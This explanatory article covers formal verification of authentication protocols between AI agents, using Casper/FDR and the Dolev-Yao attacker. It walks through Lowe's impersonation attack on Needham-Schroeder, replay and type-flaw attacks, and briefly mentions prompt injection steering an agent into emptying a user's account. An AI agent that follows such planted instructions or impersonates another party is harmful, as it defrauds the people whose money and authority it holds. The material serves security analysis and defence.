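# Verifying mutual authentication between AI agents with Casper/FDR, and what the Dolev-Yao threat model leaves out

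## What problem does authentication between AI agents solve?

Authentication assures one party to an exchange of who the other party is. It is mutual when both parties get this assurance. Computers authenticate each other by running a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages that combines names, random values and cryptography. These protocols are often only a few messages long, but they are easy to get wrong, and one can fail even when none of its ciphers is broken. Since the early 1980s, researchers have built mathematical models of protocols and their attackers, along with software that searches those models for attacks. AI agents are a new application for this work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message to another agent, and it often acts with someone else's money, files or authority.

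Suppose an online shop handles returns with AI agents. A customer sends back a coat, and the planning agent managing the case asks a payments agent to refund £80. The payments agent moves money by calling a banking tool, which is ordinary software that the bank runs, but an approval service must agree first. The payments agent therefore has three separate conversations, one with each of the other parties, and some of the messages cross networks that the shop does not control. Companies are building similar systems. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a system in which shopping agents and merchants' agents exchange messages about products, prices and orders, while a separate protocol handles payment authorisation.

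### What a receiver may need to know

When the refund request arrives, the payments agent has only a piece of text with the planning agent's name on it. Anyone able to reach the payments agent could have written that text, so the agent needs evidence of who sent it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a patient's claim. Without mutual authentication, a malicious third agent could pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims, or the insurer's agent could turn away valid claims because it doubted their source. The paper adds that a secure channel is not enough, because the agent at the other end of an encrypted connection could still be an impostor.

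Even if the request came from the planning agent, someone may have changed £80 to £8,000 or replaced the customer's account number along the way. The receiver therefore also needs to know that nobody has altered the message, a property cryptographers call integrity.

Freshness, meaning that a message is not a replay of an old one, is easier to overlook. An attacker who records a genuine request on Monday can resend it on Tuesday and Wednesday. The request still has the right sender and unaltered text, but the shop pays for the same coat three times. Similarly, a recorded approval of one refund may be accepted as approval of the next.

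The receiver also needs to know whether the sender had the right to make the request. South and colleagues distinguish authentication, which confirms an identity, from authorisation, which determines what that identity may do. The planning agent's request can be genuine, intact and new, yet exceed the £50 limit that the shop's rules place on refunds ordered by that agent. The banking tool has a harder problem because its call comes from the payments agent, and proof of that agent's identity is not evidence that anybody further up the chain had the authority to order a refund. In delegation, one party passes some of its authority to another to act on its behalf. Here, the shop delegated authority to the planning agent, which delegated it to the payments agent.

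The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats much of this as unsettled. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public what counts as strong authentication for an AI agent, how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys, and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In a post based on those responses, NIST observed that many of the challenges have troubled identity management for decades.

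### The links between the parties

Two open standards cover most of the traffic in the refund example. One, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), connects AI applications to outside systems such as databases, search engines and business software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how the owner of data or a tool exposes it through an MCP server, and an AI application connects to that server as a client. Here the bank would run the server, and the payments agent would call a refund function on it. MCP's main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project, which announced the figure together with the July 2026 version of the protocol. That version retired the opening handshake and the session identifier, so a server can no longer rely on an earlier MCP handshake to interpret a request. Each request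 instead carries the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities.

The Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) covers communication between the planning agent and the payments agent. Google launched it in April 2025, and in August 2026 it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent card is a public file that lists what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message carries content between the agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The planning agent would read the payments agent's card, send a message asking for the refund, and follow the resulting task until it completes or fails. A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque, so the planning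 agent cannot see which model the payments agent runs on, what tools it has or what it plans to do. Apart from what the shop has set up in advance, the planning agent learns about the payments agent only through messages.

The approval service is one kind of oversight service, meaning a service that approves, records, monitors, limits or stops what agents do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar "oversight layer", which combines a monitoring system that detects when an agent's work needs outside intervention with an interface through which a person or a trusted automated system can step in, for instance by rejecting an action. The paper proposes this layer partly because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads and so gets it to, for example, empty a user's bank account. An oversight service needs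 authentication in both directions. The payments agent has to know that the "yes" came from the approval service and concerns this refund, and the approval service has to know who is asking and about what. An attacker who cannot forge an approval may still be able to block a refusal, so the payments agent has to treat silence as refusal.

### The cryptographic parts

In public-key cryptography, each party publishes a public key and keeps a matching private key secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the payments agent's public key, but only the holder of the corresponding private key can read it.

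A digital signature uses such a key pair in the other direction. The planning agent computes the signature from its private key and the exact text of its request, and anyone with the public key can check the result. The check fails if even one digit of the amount is changed, so a valid signature is evidence that the request came from the planning agent and was not altered. Strictly, it is evidence that someone with the private key signed this text, so it identifies the planning agent only while no one else has the key.

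Replay works because signatures do not expire by themselves. A nonce is a random value that a party uses only once. If the payments agent sends a new nonce for each request and accepts only a signed request containing that nonce, it will reject Monday's recording when someone replays it on Tuesday.

Public-key operations are slow, so parties with many messages to exchange usually agree on a session key, a shared secret that they discard when the conversation ends. They use it to encrypt each message and to attach a short code that lets the recipient detect any alteration.

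Diffie-Hellman key exchange lets two parties agree on such a key even if an eavesdropper reads every message. Both parties start from two public numbers, g and p. One picks a secret number a and sends g^a mod p (the remainder after dividing g^a by p). The other picks a secret number b and sends g^b mod p. Each then raises the value it received to the power of its own secret, mod p, and both get g^(ab) mod p. For large, well-chosen numbers, no publicly known method lets an eavesdropper with an ordinary computer work out that result from the two values sent. But the exchange gives neither party any evidence of who is at the other end. An attacker in the middle can run one exchange with each party and relay everything between them, so many protocols have the parties sign the values they send.

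All of this depends on the receiver having the right public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a given name. The signer is a certificate authority, an organisation whose own key the receiver already trusts. If the authority certifies the wrong key, the receiver will check every signature correctly and still accept an impostor.

### The Dolev-Yao attacker

In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, Dolev and Yao (1983) began by observing that public-key encryption usually defeats an eavesdropper who only listens, but a badly designed protocol may still be vulnerable to a "saboteur" who impersonates users and alters or replays messages. They wrote that informal arguments for a protocol's security were prone to error. They wanted a precise model, and their first example illustrates the need for one.

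Suppose a planning agent A wants to send a payments agent B a secret M, such as the customer's account number. E_B(M) denotes M encrypted with B's public key. A sends B the message (A, E_B(M), B), which contains the sender's name, the encrypted text and the receiver's name. B decrypts the text and acknowledges it by returning the secret encrypted with A's public key, in the message (B, E_A(M), A). A saboteur Z, an ordinary user of the network with its own keys, can intercept the first message, replace A's name with its own, and send B (Z, E_B(M), B). B follows the rules, so it decrypts M and replies with (B, E_Z(M), Z). Z decrypts the reply with its own key and gets the account number without breaking any encryption.

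The repair is to put the sender's name inside the encryption, where Z cannot change it. A then sends E_B(MA), meaning M followed by A's name, and B answers with E_A(MB). Dolev and Yao proved this version secure in their model. They then tried to improve it with a second layer of encryption, so that A sends E_B(E_B(M)A) and B answers E_A(E_A(M)B). This made the protocol breakable again, by an attack few people would find by looking at it. Z captures B's answer, treats it as an encrypted secret of Z's own, wraps it in the prescribed format and opens a new conversation with A. A removes the layers and returns the contents encrypted with Z's key. Z now holds E_A(M), and one more conversation of the same kind yields M.

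A machine can find the attack because the 1983 paper models each message as a symbolic term, an expression built from names, secrets and operations, rather than as bits. Each user X has an encryption operator E_X and a decryption operator D_X, and the only property that matters is that they cancel: E_X D_X = D_X E_X = 1. The saboteur may apply any E_X, its own D_Z, and any operations it can induce the other parties to perform. A protocol is insecure if some sequence of these operations cancels everything in front of M. In the first example, B's reply to Z has the effect of E_Z D_B, so the attack is D_Z E_Z D_B E_B M = M.

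Dolev and Yao proved that the simplest protocols, in which the parties only encrypt and decrypt, are secure if and only if they meet two conditions. The secret must always be encrypted under at least one of the two parties' keys, and no party may apply its own decryption operator in a reply without also applying its own encryption operator. B breaks the second condition in the first example. For protocols that also add names to the text, Dolev and Yao gave an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether a protocol is secure.

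The attacker model has stayed in use longer than those particular results. A Dolev-Yao attacker can read, block, replay, alter and create messages, so for practical purposes it controls the network. It can also take part as a legitimate user, starting conversations with anyone and being contacted by others. The 1983 paper assumes that nobody can break the encryption or tamper with the public directory of keys (the job that certificates do now), and that only user X knows X's private key, D_X. In the refund example, this attacker handles every message between the four parties but can never sign as the payments agent.

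Dolev and Yao asked only whether the saboteur could learn M. The refund raises a different worry. It might do no harm if everyone knew that the shop owed somebody £80, as long as nobody could forge the request. Later researchers used the same attacker to study other properties, including authentication.

Model checking is one way to get the answers. An analyst writes a finite model of the system, with rules for what each party does when it receives a message and for how the attacker can take messages apart and put them together. The analyst then states a condition that should always hold. For the refund, the condition might be that whenever the payments agent accepts a request as the planning agent's, the planning agent sent it. A model checker then explores every state the model can reach. If the condition fails in one of them, the program prints the steps that led there, which are an attack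 on the model. FDR is a model checker, and Casper compiles protocol descriptions into input for it.

Papers in this tradition often call any participant in a protocol an "agent", a usage much older than language models. Below, "party" means any such participant, and "agent" means only an AI agent. The distinction matters because an honest party in a protocol model follows its role exactly and keeps its keys secret, while a language model decides what the planning agent asks for. The payments agent may need to know who sent a message, whether it was altered, whether it is fresh, and whether the sender was authorized to make the request. Which of these can a check against the Dolev-Yao attacker establish?

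## How does Casper/FDR search for an attack?

A check establishes only the conditions that an analyst writes down, and only for the parties and the attacker that the analyst describes. A short protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder designed in 1978 to let two parties authenticate each other shows what goes into such a description. Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, showed how an intruder could impersonate one of them.

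The core of the protocol is three messages between an initiator A and a responder B. E_B(...) means encryption with B's public key. A chooses the nonce na, and B chooses the nonce nb.

1. A → B: E_B(na, A)
2. B → A: E_A(na, nb)
3. A → B: E_B(nb)

One of the following two arguments is wrong, though it is hard to tell which from reading the messages. Only B can open message 1, so when na comes back in message 2, A has reason to conclude that B is at the other end. By the same reasoning, only A can open message 2, so when nb comes back in message 3, B should conclude that A is at the other end.

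In four of the full protocol's seven messages, the parties fetch each other's public keys from a key server. Denning and Sacco had already pointed out in 1981 that an attacker could replay old, compromised keys at this stage. Lowe left the key server out by assuming that each party starts with the other's correct public key.

### The input file

The Casper manual, by Lowe, Broadfoot and colleagues (2009), in *Casper*, uses this protocol as its first example. An input file has two parts. One defines the protocol in general terms, and for Needham-Schroeder it looks like this (lines that begin with two dashes are comments):

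```
#Free variables
A, B : Agent
na, nb : Nonce
-- PK looks up a party's public key, SK its private key
PK : Agent -> PublicKey
SK : Agent -> SecretKey
-- what one key of a pair locks, the other opens
InverseKeys = (PK, SK)

#Processes
INITIATOR(A, na) knows PK, SK(A)
-- neither role knows the other's private key
RESPONDER(B, nb) knows PK, SK(B)

#Protocol description
-- line 0 is the instruction that starts the run
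0.    -> A : B
1.  A -> B : {na, A}{PK(B)}
-- B returns A's nonce with one of its own
2.  B -> A : {na, nb}{PK(A)}
3.  A -> B : {nb}{PK(B)}

#Specification
Secret(A, na, [B])
Secret(B, nb, [A])
-- authentication, once in each direction
Agreement(A, B, [na, nb])
Agreement(B, A, [na, nb])
```

The free variables are typed placeholders. Casper's type `Agent` means any party. The `InverseKeys` line marks each party's public and private keys as a pair.

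Under `#Processes`, the analyst names the two roles and lists what each party knows at the start. The initiator has its own name, a nonce, its private key and a way to look up anyone's public key. Casper uses this list to check that no party has to send something it could not have built, or read something it could not decrypt.

The protocol description is deliberately close to the notation in research papers. Casper fills in the obvious behaviour by default. The receiver checks any value in a message that it already knows, so A will accept any nb in message 2 but only the na that it sent. Line 0 has no sender because it stands for the user, or whatever else tells A to contact B. The manual assumes that the attacker can neither overhear this instruction nor fake it. That assumption is natural for a person at a keyboard, but for an AI agent, line 0 stands for everything that leads the model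 to open a conversation.

The specification states the properties the protocol should have. `Secret(A, na, [B])` means that if A runs the protocol with B, and B is not the attacker, the attacker never learns na. `Agreement(A, B, [na, nb])` means that if B finishes a run apparently with A, then A has been running the protocol as initiator with B, with the same two nonces. Each such run of B's must also match a separate run of A's. Casper offers weaker and stronger variants of this property, so what a successful check establishes depends on the variant used.

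The rest of the file describes one particular system to search.

```
#Actual variables
Alice, Bob, Mallory : Agent
Na, Nb, Nm : Nonce

#Functions
symbolic PK, SK

#System
-- one run each
INITIATOR(Alice, Na)
RESPONDER(Bob, Nb)

#Intruder Information
Intruder = Mallory
-- what the attacker holds at the start
IntruderKnowledge = {Alice, Bob, Mallory, Nm, PK, SK(Mallory)}
```

Here the placeholders get values, including three parties (Alice, Bob and Mallory) and three nonces. The keyword `symbolic` makes Casper generate its own symbols for the keys, because the search does no real encryption. Alice plays the initiator once and Bob plays the responder once. Mallory, the attacker, knows everyone's name and public key, one nonce, and Mallory's own private key.

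FDR can explore every state only if the system is finite. Besides giving a general definition of the protocol, the analyst must therefore decide how many parties take part, how often each one runs the protocol and how many nonces exist.

### What Casper generates

Casper translates the file into Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), a mathematical language for systems whose parts exchange messages. Before Casper, analysts wrote the CSP themselves, which Lowe (1998) called tedious and error-prone. The manual adds that even experts made mistakes that were hard to spot.

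A CSP process is a description of the events that something can take part in, and in what order. An arrow means "and then". Leaving out some detail, the process for an initiator is:

request to contact b → running with b → send message 1 → receive message 2 → send message 3 → commit to b → stop

The events "running" and "commit" are markers that record a party's state, not messages. "Running with b" means that the initiator has started a run that it takes to be with b, and "commit to b" means that it has finished the run and accepts b as the other party. The responder's process has matching markers. Saying that Bob "believes" he has talked to Alice means that Bob's process has performed the event "commit to Alice".

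Lowe's *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) adds the attacker to a hand-written model through its message events. The attacker can intercept any message an honest party sends, and any message an honest party receives may be fake. The party's process is the same either way, so it cannot tell whether a message it sent was intercepted or one it received was fake.

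Mallory is a process too, and its state is the set of terms that Mallory knows. Every message that passes over the network adds to the set. The same paper gives the rules by which an attacker can get new terms from old ones:

- Pairing: from x and y, make the pair (x, y).
- Splitting: from the pair (x, y), take out x and y.
- Encrypting: from x and a key k, make x encrypted with k.
- Decrypting: from x encrypted with k, together with the inverse of k, take out x.

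Suppose Alice sends Mallory E_Mallory(Na, Alice). Mallory has the matching private key, so decryption gives the pair (Na, Alice) and splitting gives Na. Since Mallory also knows Bob's public key, pairing and encryption yield E_Bob(Na, Alice), a valid first message to Bob. If Mallory instead intercepts E_Alice(Na, Nb), the decryption rule does not apply. Mallory can keep the encrypted message and replay it whole, but cannot read it or change part of it. The model builds in the Dolev-Yao assumption that the cryptography holds by including no rule for guessing a nonce or breaking a cipher.

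At every point, the Mallory process can send any message of the right form that the rules can produce. FDR tries all of them, so nobody has to program Mallory with a strategy.

### Trace refinement

A trace is a sequence of events that a process can perform, starting from the beginning. FDR takes two processes, a specification and an implementation, and tests whether every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification. If so, the implementation refines the specification:

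traces(SYSTEM) ⊆ traces(SPEC)

Take the refund from earlier and reduce it to two events, "request" (the planning agent asks for a refund) and "pay" (the payments agent pays it). A specification could be the process

SPEC = request → pay → SPEC

which allows the empty trace, ⟨request⟩, ⟨request, pay⟩, ⟨request, pay, request⟩ and so on. Now suppose that the payments agent accepts replays. Its system can perform ⟨request, pay, pay⟩. SPEC does not allow a second "pay" until there has been a second "request", so the refinement fails, and FDR returns ⟨request, pay, pay⟩ as the counterexample.

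Trace refinement rules out bad sequences of events but does not require good ones to occur, so a payments agent that never pays anyone would pass this test. The test could not reasonably require a protocol to finish, because this attacker can block every message.

The authentication condition for Needham-Schroeder has the same shape. Lowe's specification for the initiator is, in effect,

SPEC = Alice running with Bob → Bob commits to Alice → SPEC

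with all other events free to occur at any time. If the system has a trace in which Bob commits to Alice and Alice was never running with Bob, somebody has impersonated Alice.

Casper generates three assertions for FDR from the file above: that the nonces stay secret, that the initiator is authenticated to the responder, and that the responder is authenticated to the initiator. FDR finds an attack on the secrecy assertion in which Mallory learns Nb. It finds essentially the same attack on the authentication of Alice to Bob, but none on the authentication of Bob to Alice. So only the argument about na was sound, not the one about nb, and a protocol meant for mutual authentication authenticates only Bob to Alice.

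### Lowe's attack

The attack interleaves two runs of the protocol. Alice has a legitimate run with Mallory, while Mallory runs the protocol with Bob, posing as Alice.

1. Alice → Mallory: E_Mallory(Na, Alice). Alice has some ordinary reason to contact Mallory and starts a run.
2. Mallory, posing as Alice → Bob: E_Bob(Na, Alice). Mallory has opened Alice's message and encrypted the contents again with Bob's key.
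3. Bob → Alice: E_Alice(Na, Nb). Bob answers correctly, and Mallory intercepts the answer but cannot read it.
4. Mallory → Alice: E_Alice(Na, Nb). Mallory passes Bob's answer on unchanged. Alice is waiting for a message of exactly this form from Mallory, containing Na and some new nonce.
5. Alice → Mallory: E_Mallory(Nb). Alice decrypts the message and, as the protocol requires, returns the new nonce to the party at the other end of her run. Mallory can read this one.
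6. Mallory, posing as Alice → Bob: E_Bob(Nb). Bob gets his nonce back and commits to Alice.

Mallory could not decrypt Bob's answer, so Mallory got Alice to do it. Lowe calls this using Alice as an oracle. Alice's record of events is accurate, since she set out to talk to Mallory and did, but Bob's is false. The trace that FDR returns contains "Alice running with Mallory" but not "Alice running with Bob". The system can then perform "Bob commits to Alice", which the specification forbids after such a trace.

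The harm depends on what Bob does next. Lowe notes that earlier writers had suggested including the two nonces in later messages to prove who sent them, because only Alice and Bob would know them. Mallory now knows both, so if Bob is a bank, Mallory can send an order in Alice's name to move £1,000 into Mallory's account. In the refund example, if the agents used this protocol and the planning agent asked a courier company's agent about a parcel, the courier's agent could use that exchange to impersonate the planning agent to the payments agent. It could do this without stealing a key, even if the planning agent had done nothing wrong.

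Lowe's 1995 paper presents the attack without mentioning any tool, and he wrote the CSP in the 1996 paper himself, before the account of Casper was published. Later accounts often credit Casper with the discovery anyway. Cremers, Lafourcade and Nadeau, for example, write in *Comparing State Spaces in Automatic Security Protocol Analysis* that Lowe found the flaw with "Casper/FDR". Another program could also find the flaw. In *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, Meadows compared FDR on the same protocol with the NRL Protocol Analyzer, a special-purpose tool from the US Naval Research Laboratory. According to Cremers and colleagues, she judged the two tools complementary, though hers was considerably slower.

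### The repair

Lowe's repair adds one field. Bob puts his own name inside the encrypted part of message 2:

B → A: E_A(B, na, nb)

In step 3 of the attack, Bob now sends E_Alice(Bob, Na, Nb). Mallory can still forward this to Alice, but Alice is in a run with Mallory and expects to find Mallory's name in the message. She finds Bob's instead and stops, so she does not send Nb back to Mallory. Mallory cannot change the name without Alice's private key to open the message, and cannot build a new message with the right name without knowing Nb.

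Dolev and Yao's repair in the previous section also moved a name inside the encryption. Lowe presents his own fix as an instance of Abadi and Needham's rule that a message should name any party whose identity is essential to its meaning. Needham and Schroeder included A's name in message 1, as the rule requires, but left B's name out of message 2, where it was just as necessary.

When Lowe ran FDR on the repaired protocol, again with one initiator and one responder, it found no attack. The 1996 paper then proves by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply an attack on this small one. Most checks are not backed by such a proof.

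A later tool, described in *An On-the-Fly Model-Checker for Security Protocol Analysis* (Basin, Mödersheim and Viganò, 2003), did find an attack on Needham-Schroeder with Lowe's fix. It is a type-flaw attack, in which a party takes one kind of data for another, such as a name for a nonce. Lowe's model could not contain such an attack because it fixed the type of every field, so only a nonce could appear where the protocol called for one. Whether the attack matters in practice depends on whether real software can confuse the two, which an implementer can prevent by labelling the fields. The Casper manual has a section on how to look for type flaws.

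### An attacker with an account

A complete outsider cannot carry out Lowe's attack. It begins when Alice chooses to talk to Mallory, who needs a valid key pair to read what Alice sends in steps 1 and 5. Without `SK(Mallory)` in the input file, Mallory can still intercept and replay everything on the network but never learns Na or Nb, so the attack fails.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham had published a proof of the protocol in a formal logic of authentication, now called BAN logic. The flaw seems to have lasted so long because of different assumptions about the intruder, which is how Cremers and colleagues explain the oversight. Lowe's intruder, like Dolev and Yao's saboteur, is an ordinary user of the network.

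So the model already includes dishonest participants. It also covers honest participants who lose control of a key, because an attacker with Bob's private key can do anything Bob could do. In Cremers and colleagues' general version of the model, the attacker has corrupted one party and holds all of its long-term secrets, and the other parties don't know which one it is. A check therefore tests what the honest parties can still rely on, but gives no assurance about a run with the corrupted party. The condition `Secret(A, na, [B])`, for example, does not apply when B is the attacker, because nothing can stop B from revealing what A has told it.

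This matters for AI agents because many worries about them concern insiders. In the model, an outside company's agent with a genuine certificate and bad intentions is Mallory. But the model has no category between an honest party and one the attacker fully controls, so an agent counts as honest if it follows the protocol, even when it sends requests that someone else planted in its input.

### From one protocol to many

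The choice of system is up to the analyst, and the manual shows how much depends on it with the Wide-mouthed-frog protocol. In this protocol A invents a session key and sends it, with a timestamp, to a server that both parties trust. The server puts a new timestamp on the key and forwards it to B. Lowe and colleagues check four systems:

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| Alice starts one run, Bob responds to one | No attack |
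| Alice can both start a run and respond to one; Bob is absent | The attacker sends Alice's own message back to her, and she takes it for a key from Bob |
| Bob can respond twice, one run after the other | The attacker replays the server's message, and Bob records two sessions where Alice wanted one |
| The server can run three times, with a longer clock | The attacker bounces the message off the server until it is too old, while its timestamp stays fresh |

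The input file that produces the first attack differs by one line from the one that produces the clean result. The manual advises starting with a small system and working upwards, because larger systems take much longer to check. It also reports, from experience, that most attacks show up in fairly small systems. That is a good reason to use the tool, but it leaves open what to conclude when the search finds no attack.

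Single examples can make a method look better than it is, so researchers also tested it on collections of protocols. In *Analyzing a Library of Security Protocols using Casper and FDR*, Donovan, Norris and Lowe (1999) applied the two tools to a whole library and put some of the Casper scripts online. Basin and colleagues, who cite that study, later tested a rival tool, OFMC, on the standard Clark/Jacob library. OFMC found attacks on 32 of the library's 33 flawed protocols, taking less than four seconds for each and less than a minute in total on a PC of the time. More than half of the attacks were replays or type flaws. OFMC missed a protocol in which a party may sign a message it cannot fully read, because the tool's input language could not yet express the goal that this weakness violates.

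These numbers are evidence of how well a tool finds flaws in short protocols already known to have them. They do not measure how often it misses flaws that nobody has found by other means. The miss is still instructive, because a checker can only look for violations of a condition that someone has written down.

### The state of the tools

Both tools are still available, but neither shows much sign of recent development. The manual quoted here describes version 1.12 of Casper, from September 2009. The University of Oxford's *Improvements to the Security Protocol compiler Casper* describes a summer project in which Tom Gibson-Robinson improved on the early versions. He automated a technique for verifying some protocols in systems of any size, and let analysts write conditions in a temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The download page, Lowe's *Casper*, still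 offers the program and a library of example files, and describes the program's output as suitable for FDR3, a version of the checker from 2013.

The current version of FDR is FDR4, which the Cocotec website dates to October 2016. The University of Oxford developed it. Academic users can get a free licence, but companies must pay. The checker can now handle much larger systems. The Casper manual describes systems with up to a few million states, whereas Cocotec's *FDR4* advertises checks of processes with billions of states, using many processor cores or a cluster of machines.

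As of April 2026, the newest release in Cocotec's *Release Notes* was version 4.2.7 from May 2020, which fixed a problem connecting to the licensing servers. An October 2017 entry is more relevant to anyone who relies on a clean result. It records a fix for a compiler bug that could make some refinement checks return wrong results if they ran after other checks in the same session, though only for extremely small state machines.

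## What does "no attack found" establish?

If FDR finds no attack, no trace of the model violates the property the analyst specified. "The payments agent authenticates the planning agent" could mean several different properties, and a protocol can satisfy one but not another that sounds similar. Even if the analyst specified the right property, the result applies to a real system only to the extent that the model matches it. The model covers a fixed number of runs with a fixed set of honest participants, treats the cryptography as perfect, and omits the software.

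### Secrecy

A value is secret if the attacker doesn't learn it in any trace. Casper has two versions of this check: `Secret` covers only runs that a party completes, while `StrongSecret` also covers incomplete runs. Lowe and colleagues consider it debatable whether a leak in an incomplete run is an attack, because a party that never finishes the run will probably not use the value.

Secrecy can hold for one party and fail for the other, even when both have the same value. Basin (2018), in *Symbolic verification of cryptographic protocols using Tamarin*, gives an example with a single message:

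A → B: E_B(A, na)

A can rely on na staying secret because only B can decrypt the message, but B has no such assurance, since anyone can pick a number, put A's name beside it and encrypt both with B's public key. If the planning agent sent a session key this way, the payments agent would have no good reason to use it for anything confidential.

### Four meanings of authentication

*A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (Lowe, 1997) ranks four authentication properties by strength. Each has the form "if B finishes a run apparently with A, then A was running the protocol too", and they differ in how much they require of A's run. *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* (Wilson, Asplund and Johansson) writes them as formulas over two markers that also appear in Casper's processes. Commit(B, A, n) means B has finished a run that it takes to be with A, using the data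 n. Running(A, B, n) means A has been in a run that it takes to be with B, using the data n.

| Property | What a trace with Commit(B, A, n) must also contain |
|---|---|
| Aliveness | Running(A, x, m), for some party x and some data m |
| Weak agreement | Running(A, B, m), for some data m |
| Non-injective agreement | Running(A, B, n) |
| Injective agreement | Running(A, B, n), and no other Commit with the data n |

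Casper's versions of the two strongest properties also require A and B to agree on which of them is the initiator and which is the responder.

Lowe's definitions require A's run to come before B's commit, but the formulas do not. Wilson and colleagues prove that this makes no difference. If a protocol had a trace in which B commits before A starts, the attacker could block every message after the commit. That would leave a shorter trace in which B commits and A never runs, so the protocol would fail the property even without the ordering requirement.

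Some protocols do not even achieve aliveness. In one of Basin's examples, two parties share a secret key. The initiator sends a nonce encrypted with that key. The responder returns the nonce unencrypted, along with an encrypted nonce of its own, which the initiator decrypts and sends back. An attacker can send the initiator's first message back to it, as if the other party were starting a second run. The initiator, acting as responder in that run, decrypts its own nonce and sends it out with another encrypted one. The attacker returns this reply as the answer to the original challenge, and the initiator accepts it, though the other party may have been offline the whole time.

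Aliveness without weak agreement is easy to produce too. Say the payments agent B wants to know whether the planning agent A is there:

1. B → A: B, E_A(nb)
2. A → B: nb

Only A can decrypt nb, so when nb comes back, A must have been running the protocol. But B's name is sent unprotected, so the attacker can replace it with the name of the courier company's agent, and A will respond as if to that agent. Lowe's attack on Needham-Schroeder leaves Bob in the same position, since Alice was running the protocol, but with Mallory rather than Bob.

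For the remaining steps, let S_A(...) be a text together with A's signature on it. Suppose the planning agent asks for a refund like this:

A → B: S_A(A, B), £80

The signature shows that A was running the protocol with B, which is weak agreement. The amount is outside the signature, so the attacker can change it to £8,000, and then the two parties disagree about the data. Moving the amount inside gives non-injective agreement:

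A → B: S_A(A, B, £80)

The attacker can no longer change anything, but can deliver the message three times. B then commits three times, and all three commits match the same run of A's, which injective agreement forbids. *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* (2008), which describes how the prover ProVerif handles these properties, expresses injectivity by requiring that if one event happens n times, the event that should precede it must have happened at least n times.

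The planning agent could add an order number, and the payments agent could keep a list of the orders it has refunded and reject duplicates. That gives injective agreement, but the attacker can still hold the request back and deliver it six months later, when the shop may have settled the matter by bank transfer. Recentness also requires that A's run took place within some time limit before B finished. In Casper, an analyst can add this limit to any of the four properties, for example with `TimedAgreement`.

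If the signed request includes an unpredictable nonce from the payments agent, the signature cannot be older than that agent's current run and matches no other run. Wilson and colleagues prove a general version of this, which Lowe had suggested. The nonce has to be unpredictable because otherwise an attacker could collect the signed request in advance.

Lowe's hierarchy has no property suited to much web traffic. In an ordinary connection over TLS, the protocol that secures web pages, only the server proves its identity. Because the server does not know who the client is, weak agreement and every stronger property fail, even if the two sides agree on all the data. Wilson and colleagues therefore define one-way versions of the two strongest properties, which require Running(A, x, n) instead of Running(A, B, n). They note that a well-known formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3 established the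 one-way property without injectivity, so it did not prove that TLS prevents replays. They stress that ruling out replays requires proving a stronger property, and that the lack of such a proof in this analysis is not evidence that replays against TLS work.

### How many runs does the result cover?

A Casper check covers only the runs listed in the system section of the input file. For his repair of Needham-Schroeder, Lowe proved by hand that the result for one small system extends to all larger ones. Lowe (1999) then proved that, for any protocol and environment meeting certain conditions, if a system with one honest party in each role has no attack on secrecy, no larger system has one either. This strongly justifies checking small systems, but it concerns secrecy, and the refund depends mainly on agreement. The conditions also exclude some well-known protocols, including version 5 of Kerberos,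 which many organisations use for logging in.

The Casper manual describes another method, which does extend to agreement. It relies on the fact that parties usually only store, send and compare nonces. The particular values don't matter, so a model can reuse a few of them and still behave as if the supply were endless. The model also folds most of the honest parties into the attacker's process, which can then obtain any reply they would have given. Only the party whose conclusion the analyst wants to test remains separate. One run of that party is enough to test secrecy or non-injective agreement, while injective agreement needs two. If FDR finds no attack on such a system, none exists for any number of parties and runs.

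The conditions are fairly restrictive. No party may test that two values are different, so the analyst cannot include a rule such as "do not open a session with yourself". The technique also doesn't work with Casper's secure channels, which are the natural way to describe a protocol that runs on top of TLS. It can miss attacks when part of a protocol repeats. The manual gives an example in which a user fetches a ticket once and presents it to a server many times. The standard version finds no attack, but the repeated part does not achieve injective agreement. Casper finds the flaw only after the analyst tells it which messages repeat.

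Two newer tools, ProVerif and Tamarin, cover unlimited runs from the start. Like Casper and FDR, they represent messages as symbolic terms and assume a Dolev-Yao attacker. *Formal Verification of Security Protocols* (Delaune, 2026) describes them as the two main tools for this kind of analysis and reports that researchers have applied them to TLS 1.3, the Signal messaging protocol, payment cards and 5G phone networks.

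No algorithm can decide, for every protocol, whether it keeps a value secret over any number of runs, even if the messages have a maximum length. A tool that handles unlimited runs must therefore sometimes fail to give an answer. For a fixed number of runs the question is decidable but NP-complete, so the time needed to answer it can grow very steeply with the size of the protocol.

ProVerif, which Bruno Blanchet developed in 2001, turns a protocol into rules about what the attacker can learn. The responder's step in Needham-Schroeder, for example, becomes roughly "if the attacker has E_B(x, y), the attacker can get E_y(x, nb)". The rules can apply any number of times, so they cover unlimited runs, but they omit some facts about how often and in what order things happened. ProVerif may therefore derive an attack that no real run could produce, and report that it cannot prove the property.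 It may also run forever. But any property it does prove holds in the model. Extensions in 2018 and 2022 reduced the particular difficulty it had with protocols whose memory changes, such as a payments agent's list of refunded orders.

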